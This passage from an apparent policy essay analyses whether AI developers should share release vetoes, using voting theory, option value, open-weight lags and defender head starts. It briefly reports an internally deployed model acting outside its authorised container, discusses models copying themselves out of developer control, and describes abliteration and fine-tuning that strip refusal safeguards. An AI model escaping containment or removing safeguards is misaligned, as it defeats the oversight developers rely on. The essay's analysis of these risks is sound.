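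A veto holder should instead lower the threshold for voting yes, assuming that every other member favours the release. Because the mathematical model is symmetrical, the best thresholds for veto holders are the same numbers with a minus sign, −0.54 for two members and −1 for four. A member of a group of four who estimates an AI model's value at −0.8, and so expects it to do harm, should therefore vote yes. That vote leads to a release only if the other three also vote yes, and in that case −0.8 was probably too low.

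*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a LessWrong post, uses a simpler model to show that rational actors won't all follow their own impressions. In its example, a group of scientists has accidentally created an airborne form of HIV, and any of them could publish the discovery. Each has an impression that publication would be good or bad, and all are equally likely to be right. Suppose each scientist publishes whenever their own impression is favourable. A scientist with a favourable impression then knows that publishing makes a difference only if all the others had unfavourable ones. With five scientists who are each right 84% of the time, as in the earlier examples, one favourable impression against four unfavourable ones gives odds of 149 to 1 that publication would do harm. The scientist should therefore stay silent, which contradicts the supposition that each one publishes on a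 favourable impression.

But universal silence isn't stable either. If everyone stays silent whatever they think, nobody can infer anything from the others' silence, so a scientist with a favourable impression should publish. The post describes a stable point in between, where scientists with favourable impressions publish only some of the time and nobody could do better by changing their own behaviour. With five scientists, and both errors equally bad, those with favourable impressions publish 46% of the time. Compared with always publishing on a favourable impression, this lowers the chance that the group publishes something harmful from 58% to 32%, and raises the chance that it suppresses something good from 0.01% to 8.5%.

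The post also considers fifteen people who are each right 75% of the time. Under its formula, each person with a favourable impression publishes about 15% of the time, and the group publishes something harmful 43% of the time, compared with 99% if everyone followed their impressions. As more people are added, the risk levels off instead of approaching certainty. For people who are right 84% of the time, the limit is about 32%. The steep rise in the first section's table therefore depends on actors not considering what other people's restraint implies. Voting is still far better, as the post acknowledges. A majority vote among the fifteen would go wrong less than 2% of the time.

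The effect is much stronger when the loss ratio is high. A single favourable impression gives odds of only 5.3 to 1 that a release is good, so a lone actor with a favourable impression should still hold back if a wrong release is more than 5.3 times as bad as a wrong block. Five careful actors who agreed on such a ratio would never release anything on their own judgement. A unanimity rule would make them less cautious, because five favourable impressions together give odds of 4,194 to 1. An advocate of the veto who relies on a high loss ratio must therefore also believe that some capable actors reject that ratio or don't reason this way.

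Either belief is plausible. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can often manage the calculation. The LessWrong post is more optimistic, citing a 2003 study by Hendricks and colleagues that found firms bid very rationally in American federal auctions. If an AI company thinks its rivals judge badly or started from different assumptions, it will also learn little from their restraint. The post argues that differing assumptions do not fully restore the curse, especially if each actor's impression is highly accurate. This argument is weaker when actors also disagree about whose impressions are accurate.

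### Why a doubter may vote yes

Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, applied this reasoning to juries. They showed that if jurors vote strategically, requiring unanimity can lead to high rates of both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals. The chance of convicting an innocent defendant can even increase with the size of the jury. This challenges the usual defense of unanimous verdicts, which is that they protect the innocent even though they let more of the guilty go free. In a vote on AI models, release corresponds to conviction and a harmful model to an innocent defendant.

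Suppose the five members from the previous section face good and harmful models equally often, and both errors are equally bad. If the other four vote according to their own impressions, a doubter's no vote changes the outcome only when all four have favourable impressions. Even counting the doubter's unfavourable impression, the odds are then 149 to 1 that the model is good, so the doubter should vote yes. But if every doubter did this, all five members would always vote yes, their votes would contain no information, and a doubter would again have reason to vote no. As with the scientists, the stable strategy for doubters lies between always following their own impressions and always voting yes.

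Let s be the probability that a doubter votes yes, and suppose that members with favourable impressions always vote yes. Then each member votes yes on a good model with probability 0.841 + 0.159s, and on a harmful one with probability 0.159 + 0.841s. A doubter will vote yes some of the time and no the rest only if the two choices are equally good when the vote is decisive. This requires the evidence from four yes votes to balance the doubter's own unfavourable impression exactly:

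(0.159/0.841) × [(0.841 + 0.159s)/(0.159 + 0.841s)]⁴ = 1

The solution is s = 0.54, so a member who thinks a model is harmful votes yes 54% of the time. Each member then approves 93% of good models and 61% of harmful ones. All five approve a harmful model with probability 0.61⁵, or about 8.5%, and at least one blocks a good model about 32% of the time. Majority rule makes each of these errors less often, at a rate of 3.1%.

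The members are voting sensibly given the unanimity rule and equal losses. They make fewer mistakes overall than they would by following their impressions, which would lead them to block 58% of good models. But they release harmful models more than 800 times as often, and the veto was meant to prevent such releases.

For other loss ratios, the ratio replaces the 1 on the right-hand side of the equation. The last column gives the best threshold for each ratio, along with the shares of harmful models released and good models blocked when members follow their impressions. Voting this way is stable at that threshold.

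| Loss ratio | Doubters who vote yes | Harmful models released | Good models blocked | Best threshold and its errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 8.5% | 32% | 3 votes: 3.1% and 3.1% |
| 10 | 20% | 0.35% | 49% | 4 votes: 0.28% and 18% |
| 50 | 6% | 0.04% | 55% | 4 votes: 0.28% and 18% |
| 100 | 2% | 0.02% | 57% | 4 votes: 0.28% and 18% |
| 150 to 4,194 | 0% | 0.01% | 58% | 5 votes: 0.01% and 58% |

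At a ratio of 10, unanimity releases slightly more harmful models than a four-vote threshold and blocks far more good ones. At 50, it releases fewer harmful models, but the improvement is too small to justify the extra good models it blocks. Once the ratio passes 149, even four yes votes cannot outweigh one unfavourable impression, so doubters vote no and the veto works as intended. *Get Rid of Unanimity* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2014) describes the equivalent case, in which a single unfavourable impression is decisive. It points out that unanimity is then the best possible rule, and that Feddersen and Pesendorfer did not consider this case.

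If a group agrees on the loss ratio, strategic voting therefore adds no new objection to the veto, because it causes problems only at ratios where unanimity was already the wrong rule. The problems are more serious when the people who choose the rule and the people who vote under it use different ratios. Suppose a government gives each of five companies a veto because it thinks a wrong release is 1,000 times worse than a wrong block, but the companies vote as if it were 10 times worse. The group will release 0.35% of harmful models, 35 times as many as the government expected. A four-vote threshold would have been better even by the government's own ratio.

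Feddersen and Pesendorfer's result about jury size also applies here, since larger unanimous groups release more harmful models. With equal losses, a unanimous group of three releases 5.7% of harmful models, a group of five 8.5% and a group of 21 about 12%. In the group of 21, members who doubt a model still vote yes 88% of the time, because each is so unlikely to be the only one who is right. If the same 21 members decided by majority, they would release about 0.01% of harmful models.

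These figures partly reflect the assumption that an impression is either favourable or unfavourable. Members with numerical estimates, as in Bostrom and colleagues' model, can save their vetoes for the cases that worry them most. In the five-member example with equal losses, each would vote no only on an estimate below about −1.14. The group would then release 5.3% of harmful models and block 7.8% of good ones. Both figures are worse than under majority rule, but 7.8% is much better than the earlier 32%. An AI developer's safety team would normally know whether it had found a minor weakness or a disaster, so the figures based on numerical estimates are probably the better guide.

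### Talking before the vote

Members of a real committee would discuss a model before voting on it. Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (2000) answered Feddersen and Pesendorfer by adding two features of real trials: discussion among jurors and the possibility of a mistrial when they cannot agree. With either addition, jurors may have no reason to vote against their own impressions. According to the paper's 1997 version, unanimity then leads to fewer trial errors than any other voting rule.

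Discussion helps because once five members have honestly reported their impressions, each knows whether the count is 4–1 or 3–2. If they also agree on the loss ratio, they will all want the same decision, so the number of votes required hardly matters. A mistrial helps because a lone no vote no longer settles the case permanently. An AI project could do something similar by sending a blocked model back for more tests and a second vote.

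But members stop sharing all their information honestly when they disagree enough about how bad each error is. Bouton and colleagues note this in *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory* (2016), crediting the finding to Coughlan and to a 2006 paper by Austen-Smith and Feddersen. In the five-member example, suppose one cautious member has a loss ratio of 200 and the other four have a ratio of 10. The cautious member will consent only if all five impressions are favourable, because a 4–1 split gives odds of 149 to 1. The other four would each accept a 4–1 split. If one of these four has an unfavourable impression, reporting it can change the result only when all the other impressions are favourable, and in that case this member would still want the model released. So this member claims to have no concerns. The cautious member can foresee this and stops believing the reports.

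Lowering the threshold to four votes does not make everyone honest, because the cautious member then has a reason to claim an unfavourable impression, to make a 4–1 split look like 3–2 and persuade the others to hold back. Still, the research Bouton and colleagues review in the 2014 paper suggests that unanimity is generally bad for sharing information, even in groups that would share it under other rules. Feddersen likewise told Chen in an interview for *Judging the Jury Vote* (2002) that unanimity "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought".

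Bouton and colleagues show an exception that favours the veto. A member who opposes a change for private reasons has no need to lie when it holds a veto, since it can block the change itself. Under majority rule, the same member must persuade others to protect its interests, which gives it a reason to invent unfavourable evidence. A company that feared a rival's release for commercial reasons could therefore do more harm to the group's discussion under majority rule than under unanimity, though under unanimity it would also stop the release.

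### A ballot with yes, no and veto

Under a unanimity rule, members can express doubt through their votes only by blocking the release. Bouton and colleagues propose a rule that lets members express doubt without blocking it. The journal version of their paper, *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule* (2018), calls this majority rule with veto power. Each member can vote yes, no or veto, and the proposal passes if a majority votes yes and nobody vetoes it. A single no vote therefore counts as evidence against the proposal but does not defeat it by itself.

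In the example with equal losses, members with favourable impressions vote yes, those with unfavourable impressions vote no, and nobody vetoes. The group makes the same decisions as under majority rule, with error rates of 3.1% each. If the loss ratio is 1,000, one unfavourable impression is enough reason to stop, so any member who has one vetoes, and the result is the same as under honest unanimity. For ratios in between, the group can require more yes votes. At a ratio of 50, a threshold of four yes votes lets the group release a model despite one no vote, and each member can still veto.

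Bouton and colleagues prove that this three-way ballot does at least as well as both unanimity and majority rule. To prove this, they note that members with common values can reproduce anything they would have done under unanimity by never voting no, and under majority rule by never vetoing. They also use McLennan's 1998 result that when members share a goal, the set of strategies that serves it best is also stable. The best stable outcome with three options therefore cannot be worse than the best with two. It is strictly better than the outcome under unanimity unless a single unfavourable impression is enough to decide the matter, in which case the two rules give the same results. Even after members have formed their impressions, none of them expects to be worse off under the three-way ballot than under unanimity, so a group that already requires unanimity could switch without opposition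 from its members.

The three-way ballot also has a second, worse equilibrium. If nobody else votes no, a single no has the same effect as a yes, so members may keep using only yes and veto, as they would under unanimity. Bouton and colleagues argue that this equilibrium is fragile, because once a few doubters try voting no, the others do better by joining them.

In Bouton and colleagues' model, members with private interests always veto, because they lose from the change whatever the facts. Their presence doesn't affect how members with common values vote. Those members know that their votes matter only if nobody else vetoes, which can happen only if no members have private interests, so they vote as if everyone shared their goal.

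Bouton and colleagues count these private vetoes as correct because they judge a voting rule by whether it passes only changes that make nobody worse off. By that standard, a company that would lose some sales is entitled to stop a release that benefits everyone else. If each of five members has a 10% chance of being such an objector, at least one will veto 41% of proposals for private reasons alone. The proof that the three-way ballot is at least as good as majority rule depends on this standard, but the proof that it is at least as good as unanimity does not, because an objector would block the same proposals under both rules.

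The European Union already uses a similar rule. Bouton explains in *What's the optimal voting rule in systems with a veto power?* that the 1997 Treaty of Amsterdam introduced "constructive abstention" for foreign and security policy. A member state can formally abstain without blocking a decision, but the proposal fails if more than a third of the members do so. Abstaining thus works like an ordinary vote against the proposal, while voting against it works like a veto. Bouton recommends the same reform for NATO and for American juries. He also mentions the danger that matters most for AI release, which is that strategic voters may accept harmful proposals too easily under ordinary unanimity. He calls this a scary prospect when there may be no way back.

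### Voting experiments

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested whether people actually vote this way. They used groups of three and six, with majority or unanimity rule, and with or without discussion before the vote. Under unanimity, a large fraction of subjects voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their own evidence pointed to innocence, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted. The theory fitted group decisions less well than individual ones, as the LessWrong post on rational unilateralists notes.

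Subjects in such experiments usually know exactly how reliable their evidence is, and AI developers do not. This difference may matter less than it seems, because Li and Suzuki (2015), in *Jury Voting without Objective Probability*, gave their subjects no probabilities and still found strategic voting. Whether members vote in turn or all at once does seem to matter. In theory, both procedures create the same perverse incentives, but subjects in *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* behaved quite differently under each.

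Bouton and colleagues ran the largest test of the three-way ballot at the University of Bonn in 2012, with 864 students in 48 sessions. In each of 50 rounds, a computer chose a blue jar or a red jar at random and showed every subject one ball from it. Groups of nine then voted, without talking, on which jar it was. Red was the status quo, so wrongly choosing blue corresponds to wrongly releasing a model, and wrongly choosing red to wrongly blocking one. Every member of the group earned 100 points for a correct decision and 10 for either kind of error. In the main version, 70% of the balls in each jar matched its colour.

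| Rule | Mistakes in the experiment | Mistakes predicted for strategic voters | Mistakes if all follow their own ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity needed for blue | 38.3% | 34.0% | 48.0% |
| Majority | 12.3% | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| Yes, no or veto | 12.7% | 9.9% | 9.9% |

The figures cover the second half of each session, after subjects had time to learn. Groups with the three-way ballot made about a third as many mistakes as groups under unanimity, and nearly as few as groups under majority rule. Subjects rarely used the veto when they could vote no without vetoing, and they used it only 2.3% of the time after drawing a red ball.

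Under unanimity, subjects who drew a red ball voted for blue 53% of the time, compared with a predicted 77%. Subjects differed widely, with 31% always blocking blue when they drew red and 41% never doing so. Because so many always blocked, groups almost never chose blue when most of their balls were red, although the theory predicted this mistake in 10% to 20% of such cases. When five of the nine balls were blue, simulations based on the subjects' actual votes produced the correct decision, blue, only 4% of the time, compared with a prediction of more than 30%.

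These results partly support the case for a veto. Some people did vote strategically, but this did not lead to the frequent wrong releases that Feddersen and Pesendorfer feared, because enough people blocked whenever their own evidence was bad. However, there were also a great many wrong blocks. The experiment penalized both errors equally, and unanimity was bound to do badly under that weighting, so the results are better evidence of how people use a veto than of whether an AI project should have one.

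Discussion might have changed the result. Bouton and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment by Goeree and Yariv, who found that the voting rule mattered much less when subjects could communicate before voting, even in cases where theory predicted that communication would not have this effect. Coughlan's reply may therefore hold more widely in practice than in theory.

The names of the options mattered a great deal. In another version of the three-way ballot, Bouton and colleagues labelled the options "blue", "abstain" and "red", with a single "red" acting as the veto. The rule was otherwise the same, but mistakes rose from 12.7% to 36.3%, which was not significantly better than under unanimity. Subjects who drew a red ball tended to choose the matching label, and so vetoed 28% of the time instead of 2%. This version has the same labels as the constructive abstention that Bouton recommends to other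 institutions. Bouton and colleagues think that experienced diplomats are unlikely to be confused by labels, which is reasonable, but a new AI body would lose nothing by labelling the option "veto".

A final version of the experiment shows that a veto is worth having when one member's evidence can outweigh everyone else's. Bouton and colleagues filled the blue jar with 99% blue balls and the red jar with only 30% red balls. A red ball was then 30 times as likely to have come from the red jar, while eight blue balls raised the odds of the blue jar only 16-fold, so one red ball outweighed eight blue ones. Groups made mistakes 10.0% of the time under unanimity, 13.3% with the three-way ballot and 29.3% under majority rule. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant. About nine in ten subjects who drew a red ball under unanimity used their veto.

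The equivalent for an AI model would be one member's testers finding near-proof of danger, such as the model reliably helping to build a pathogen, when everyone else's tests find none. If the others cannot see that evidence, or do not trust it, a majority may outvote the one member who is right. When members simply disagree about risks and benefits, an ordinary no vote is enough.

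## Which steps in AI development can be undone

A developer can take back some kinds of release but not others, whereas the argument for a veto assumes that nobody can undo a release. Withdrawing a model stops further harm but does not repair harm already done, so a release is reversible in practice only if the developer can notice trouble and withdraw the model before the damage is serious.

### From a training run to a public download

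Scaling up changes little outside the company at first. The developer can stop a training run or delete the weights, but it can't recover the money it spent or erase what people have learned. Staff who know how a new method works may move to a rival, and a rival that hears only that the method worked knows it is worth trying. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* describes most AI companies as "very leaky". Thieves may also copy the weights, and deleting the original doesn't delete a stolen copy. Harm usually appears only when someone uses the model, so the developer gets little warning of it during training.

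Internal use comes next, when a company's own staff use the model for code or research. The company can switch the model off, but can't reverse what it has already done to other people's systems. Cybersecurity incidents involving Anthropic's models came to light in July 2026. In a letter published that September, US congressman Casar complained that Anthropic had not told him how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised container, the closed computing environment meant to hold it (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). A company may thus know about harm from internal use long before anyone else does.

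If the developer gives access to a few selected users, it knows who they are, can watch what they do and can close any account, so it should notice misuse early. But it can't take back what those users have learned. If they find a software flaw, that knowledge is useful to an attacker until someone fixes the flaw. The fix then keeps protecting people even after the developer withdraws the model.

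Hosted deployment offers the same controls over far more users, but rivals can get around them by distillation, training one model on another's answers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in a statement on the company's website that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier. Shutting down the original service would not affect models that others have already trained on its output. Harm may also come after a user loses access. A developer can spot a burst of hacking requests within hours, but someone who saved instructions for making a pathogen could use them a year after being cut off.

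### Weights after release

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that open weights come with "no undo button". A licence is a poor substitute for being able to recall the weights. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it.

Safeguards don't last well either. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 finding that fine-tuning, or further training on a narrow task, typically adds only a thin "wrapper" over a model's existing abilities. A model that has learned to refuse questions about weapons may therefore still be able to answer them, and more fine-tuning can bring that ability back. Özcan and colleagues point out that users can even remove safeguards by accident when they retrain a model for a harmless purpose, and standard tests often miss the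 change.

Many people deliberately remove the safeguards from open-weight models. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 original "uncensored" models on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026. Their makers used methods such as abliteration, which suppresses the patterns inside a model that lead it to refuse. Others then repackaged each model 2.4 times on average. Three uploaders accounted for 52% of the 8,164 compressed copies, so Hugging Face could remove half of the copies by acting against them, but it couldn't reach those that people had already downloaded. The study also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used uncensored models, and classed a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. Uncensored models are therefore easy to get, though these figures don't measure how much damage they do.

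The evidence of actual harm is better for image generators. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, modified open models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Publishing a model can also weaken other companies' protections. Bengio and colleagues warn that attackers may study an open model to find flaws in similar closed ones.

The most promising safeguard is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that there is less hidden knowledge to recover. O'Brien and colleagues present this as a way to build tamper-resistant safeguards. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* guesses that removing virology data, or making a model unlearn it, might cut the risk from bioweapons by only a factor of two or three, because a determined terrorist could train the model on the missing data. Moonshot's cuts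 to the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro had a smaller effect on the model's hacking skills.

### The value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed why an irreversible step needs a stronger case than a reversible one. If a decision-maker can learn more by waiting, taking an irreversible step now gives up the chance to use that knowledge. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of a government deciding whether to clear a forest for farming. Farmland has a known value, but the forest may turn out to contain valuable genetic material. The government can still clear the forest later if it waits, but it can't undo the clearing.

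The same reasoning applies to a model that has an 80% chance of being good and a 20% chance of being harmful. Suppose a good model brings a benefit of 10 in each of two years, and a harmful one does damage of 30 in each. After the first year everyone will know which it is.

| Choice | If the model is good | If it is harmful | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never release it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Publish the weights now | +20 | −60 | 4 |
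| Wait a year, then publish if it is good | +10 | 0 | 8 |
| Host it now, withdraw it if it is harmful | +20 | −30 | 10 |

Publishing now is worth 4 and never publishing is worth 0, so a developer with only those two choices should publish. Waiting is worth 8, and the extra 4 is the quasi-option value, the gain from keeping the decision open. Hosting is worth even more because it brings a year of benefits and the developer can still stop. This assumes that a hosted model does as much good as an open one. If hosting brought less than 7.5 in the first year, waiting would be better.

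The developer must also be surer that the model is good before taking a step that can't be undone. Hosting the model now beats waiting if the odds that it is good are better than 3 to 1. Publishing the weights now beats waiting only if the odds are better than 6 to 1, because the damage would last two years, while waiting would forgo only one year of benefits. If the damage continued at the same rate for T years, the odds would have to be better than 3T to 1.

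The loss ratio can reflect irreversibility, because a wrong block lasts until the next vote, while a wrong release lasts as long as the published model remains dangerous. For the earlier group of five, who see good and harmful models equally often, the best rule is a majority at a ratio of 3 and four votes at a ratio of 6. Four votes is still the best rule at a ratio of 30, which corresponds to ten years of damage. Unanimity becomes the best rule only if the damage would last about 50 years. Few open models are likely to stay dangerous for that long, since defenders fix the flaws that older models can find, but a single engineered pandemic could do 50 years' worth of damage at once. Irreversibility therefore supports a supermajority fairly easily, but it supports a veto only if we also assume that a release could cause a catastrophe.

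The argument for waiting has limits. If another year of tests would reveal nothing, delay gains nothing, as the OECD chapter says, and the required odds fall back to 3 to 1. The chapter also describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which the option value was real but mattered much less than measuring the ordinary costs and benefits properly. Arrow and Fisher did not think that irreversibility ruled a project out. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) quotes them as saying that it reduces a project's benefits, which one then weighs against the costs as usual.

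Fisher and Hanemann add that waiting is valuable when information arrives independently of the step, as when biologists study a forest that is still standing. If people can learn only by acting, the case for some action grows stronger. An oil company, for example, may have to drill a few exploratory wells to find out whether a field holds oil. Some dangers of a model likewise appear only when many people use it, but a developer may learn about them from selected users or a hosted service without publishing the weights.

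### Votes on irreversible projects

Arrow and Fisher considered a single decision-maker. *The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules* (Messner and Polborn, 2012) models a group that votes on an irreversible project and can postpone the decision. The voters have private interests, which can change. In each of two periods, the project has an even chance of suiting a given voter. It gives that voter a benefit of 1 if it does and nothing if it doesn't, and it costs every voter the same amount, c. Voters know whether it suits them now, but not whether it will suit them later. If enough vote yes, the project runs for both periods. Otherwise they vote again in the second period, when they know their new interests.

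If the group had to decide once and for all, and every cost between 0 and 1 were equally likely, a simple majority would be the best rule. When the group can wait, the best threshold is a supermajority of between 7/11 (63.6%) and 2/3 of the voters, before rounding to whole votes. Under this rule, a group of five needs four votes.

This happens because waiting can be worth more to voters under majority rule than under unanimity. Take five voters and a project that costs each of them 0.2 per period, well below its average benefit of 0.5. A voter whom the project doesn't suit now still expects to gain 0.1 over two periods if the group adopts it now. But under majority rule they expect to gain 0.24 by waiting, because the project may well pass next time, when they may want it, so they vote no. Under unanimity a later vote would probably fail, so waiting is worth only about 0.03 and they vote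 yes.

With a bad project the effect is reversed. At a cost of 0.76, even someone whom the project currently suits expects to lose 0.02 overall. Under majority rule they still vote for it, because they expect to lose more by waiting, since others may later impose it when it doesn't suit them. Under unanimity they could veto it later, so they vote no.

High thresholds thus make voters more willing to accept good projects and more cautious about bad ones. The fixed error rates in the earlier sections leave out this advantage, but it doesn't make unanimity the best rule. By Messner and Polborn's formula, five voters gain an average of 0.224 each with a threshold of four votes, 0.216 with a simple majority and 0.198 with unanimity. Messner and Polborn state as a general result that unanimity beats a simple majority when the group can wait, but their formula gives that result only for groups of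 nine or more.

They also find that the option to wait, which never hurts a single decision-maker, can hurt a group. With more than five voters, even the best supermajority rule does worse on average than a simple majority that must decide at once. The group can avoid this problem by using a low threshold in the first vote and a high one in the second, but then someone has to judge whether a proposal is new or an old one under another name.

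Advocates of a veto cannot safely cite this work as proof that irreversibility requires a supermajority. When Messner and Polborn let the group cancel a project later, by the same supermajority, the best threshold did not fall but stayed between 7/11 and 3/4. A supermajority is useful in their model partly because projects differ in how much winners gain relative to what losers lose, and a simple majority vote does not account for that difference, whether or not the project is reversible.

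Moldovanu and Rosar (2021), in *Brexit*, give irreversibility a larger role. They model a large electorate that votes repeatedly on whether to leave a union, with winners and losers who have equal amounts at stake. A simple majority would be the best rule if the country could rejoin. If it can't, a simple majority lets the country leave too readily, partly because voters who expect it to leave soon anyway see little point in voting to stay. A threshold that is too low can then do far more harm than one that is too high. Companies voting on a release might reason the same way. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* put open models less than a year behind the best closed ones, so a company could vote yes because it expects similar weights to be public soon whatever the group decides.

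### The open-weights letter and Amodei's reply

The July 2026 dispute was partly about how much irreversibility should matter. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the companies behind the open-weights letter acted after the debut of Kimi K3, while the Trump administration was considering measures against open models. These included sanctions on Chinese developers that the administration accused of distilling American models.

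Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter dated 24 July, argues that the benefits of open weights justify the risk of losing control over them. It says that start-ups and universities can build on advanced models without paying frontier prices, that customers avoid depending on one supplier, and that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers' own. It also argues that relying on closed models is itself dangerous, because they can be breached or can fail in ways outsiders don't see, and a few of them would become single points of failure.

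Amodei replied three days later on Anthropic's website, calling open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and opposing a ban on them. Amodei argues that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese open models would protect American AI companies from competition without stopping attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. But Amodei rejects the letter's assumption that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years to organise. Amodei therefore wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The tests would have to be global and include China to be effective.

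Critics saw a commercial motive. The investor Bill Gurley, quoted in The Next Web, wrote that open weights compete with Anthropic's "corporate economic strategy". He may be right, but several signatories of the letter sell the chips and computing services that open models run on, so commercial interest doesn't favour either side's argument.

Neither side proposed a veto. Under Amodei's plan, a developer whose model passed the tests could publish it without its rivals' consent. The two sides disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more when everyone gets the same model, and the answer may well differ between hacking and biology.

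### A head start for defenders

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the release of an AI model that can help with hacking as a game between a developer, a defender and an attacker. The developer chooses how many weeks the defender may use a new model before the attacker gets it. The defender must find a software flaw, write a fix, test it and ship it, and users then take about nine weeks to install it. The attacker only has to write an exploit, after either finding the flaw or working it out from the published fix.

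Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in 2026, under a programme called Project Glasswing, before making it public. The UK AI Security Institute had found that it was the first model to complete a simulated network intrusion from start to finish. Mozilla used its early access to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser, about ten times as many as it had found with Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6.

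The success rates in the game show why the order of access matters. If both sides have Mythos Preview, the attacker needs about 7 weeks on average to find a flaw and build an exploit, while the defender needs about 10 to ship a fix. If the attacker has only Opus 4.6, the exploit takes about 12 weeks, so the defender usually ships the fix first. Upgrading both sides together from the much older GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raised the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and hardly changed the defender's overall losses. This counts against the letter's suggestion that defenders are safe if they have models comparable to the attackers', because they also need those models sooner than the attackers do.

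Landolt and colleagues simulated four successive model upgrades, with 150 random draws of the success rates for each. Giving defenders early access beat both immediate release and complete secrecy in 80% to 95% of the draws. The share reached 95% for the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, where the median head start was 12 weeks. When defenders had two flaws to handle instead of one, the best head start was 24 weeks, and attacks were about a fifth less frequent than under immediate release.

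The length of the head start is much less certain than its value. A panel of five simulated experts, all running on GPT-5.1, estimated the success rates from test results. Landolt and colleagues also had no data on what delay costs a developer, though early access remained the best choice for Mythos Preview across the range of costs they tried. The game covers only cyberattacks, where a fix can spread within months, and doesn't distinguish between a public hosted service and open weights.

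Landolt and colleagues also consider only one developer and leave competition between developers to future work. If another company published an equally capable model in week three, the attacker would have it from then on, and this is how the unilateralist's curse would cause harm. An agreement between developers to respect each other's head starts would address that problem. Its members would give up much less than under an open-ended veto, because it would only delay a release by some months.

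### How far the premise reaches

The premise that release is irreversible holds for open weights. It holds for hosted deployment and selected access only where a model could do grave harm before its developer reacts, or where theft or distillation would put the same abilities beyond recall. In most other cases, the developer can open access, monitor use and withdraw the model if necessary. There is therefore little reason to require everyone's consent before a hosted service opens, but some reason to let a single member suspend one, because members can lift a mistaken suspension at the next vote.

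Scaling up is harder to classify as reversible or irreversible. In the July reply, Amodei worries most about an authoritarian government that trains a more powerful model than anyone else has, perhaps in secret, and uses it for permanent military superiority or repression. Such a model could do irreversible harm without being released. But the irreversible step is the government's use of the model, and a government with that aim would be very unlikely to let its rivals veto its training runs.

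If a developer would accept a veto, its training run is irreversible mainly if someone could steal the weights, or the model could copy itself out of the company's control, before tests reveal the danger. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* predicts that publishing weights will probably be harmful once models can replicate on their own. The same ability would make even internal use hard to reverse. For models without it, Fisher and Hanemann's condition tends to favour training, since developers often can't find out what a larger model can do until they have built it. Anyone who wants the veto to cover scaling up therefore has to show that theft or escape is a serious risk for the particular model.

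## Whether AI developers and states fit the model

The running example gives a 58% chance of a wrong release, assuming that five developers can each release a harmful model, all want what is best for everyone, and make independent errors. Real developers only partly fit these assumptions, and a remedy that works against honest mistakes may do little about other reasons companies release too much. A veto also has to bind every capable actor, since a single developer that never agreed to it can make model weights available worldwide.

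### How many developers could release a dangerous model

The number of capable actors depends on how strong a model has to be before its release is dangerous. If only the strongest model meets that threshold, there may be only one such actor. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of any publicly available model on an index that compares models over time, so another developer could have released an equally strong model only if it already had one in private.

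Other developers soon catch up, though, and some publish their models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time between the day a closed model first reached a given score and the public release of each major open-weight model that matched it.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
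| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

Other measures mostly give longer lags. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), open models trail by about four months on Epoch AI's general index and by 4.4 months in the length of the tasks they can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a larger gap in hacking for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that leads the open-weight field on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against using one set of benchmarks to track the gap over the years, because each benchmark suits the models of its own era. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case open models are further behind the best existing models than behind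 the best publicly available ones.

The lag may also be shrinking. Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but small differences between fitted growth rates are a poor basis for a forecast.

On these figures, an open-weight developer will be able to match a dangerous ability two to seven months after it first appears in one company's closed model. The risk of a wrong release grows as more actors gain the ability. A rough count of these actors for late 2026 includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, the six companies that signed a safety commitment with the White House in September (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Adding Moonshot, Z.ai and Amazon makes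 nine. Their models are not all equally close to the frontier, so five is a reasonable working estimate of how many would have a dangerous ability a few months after it first appears.

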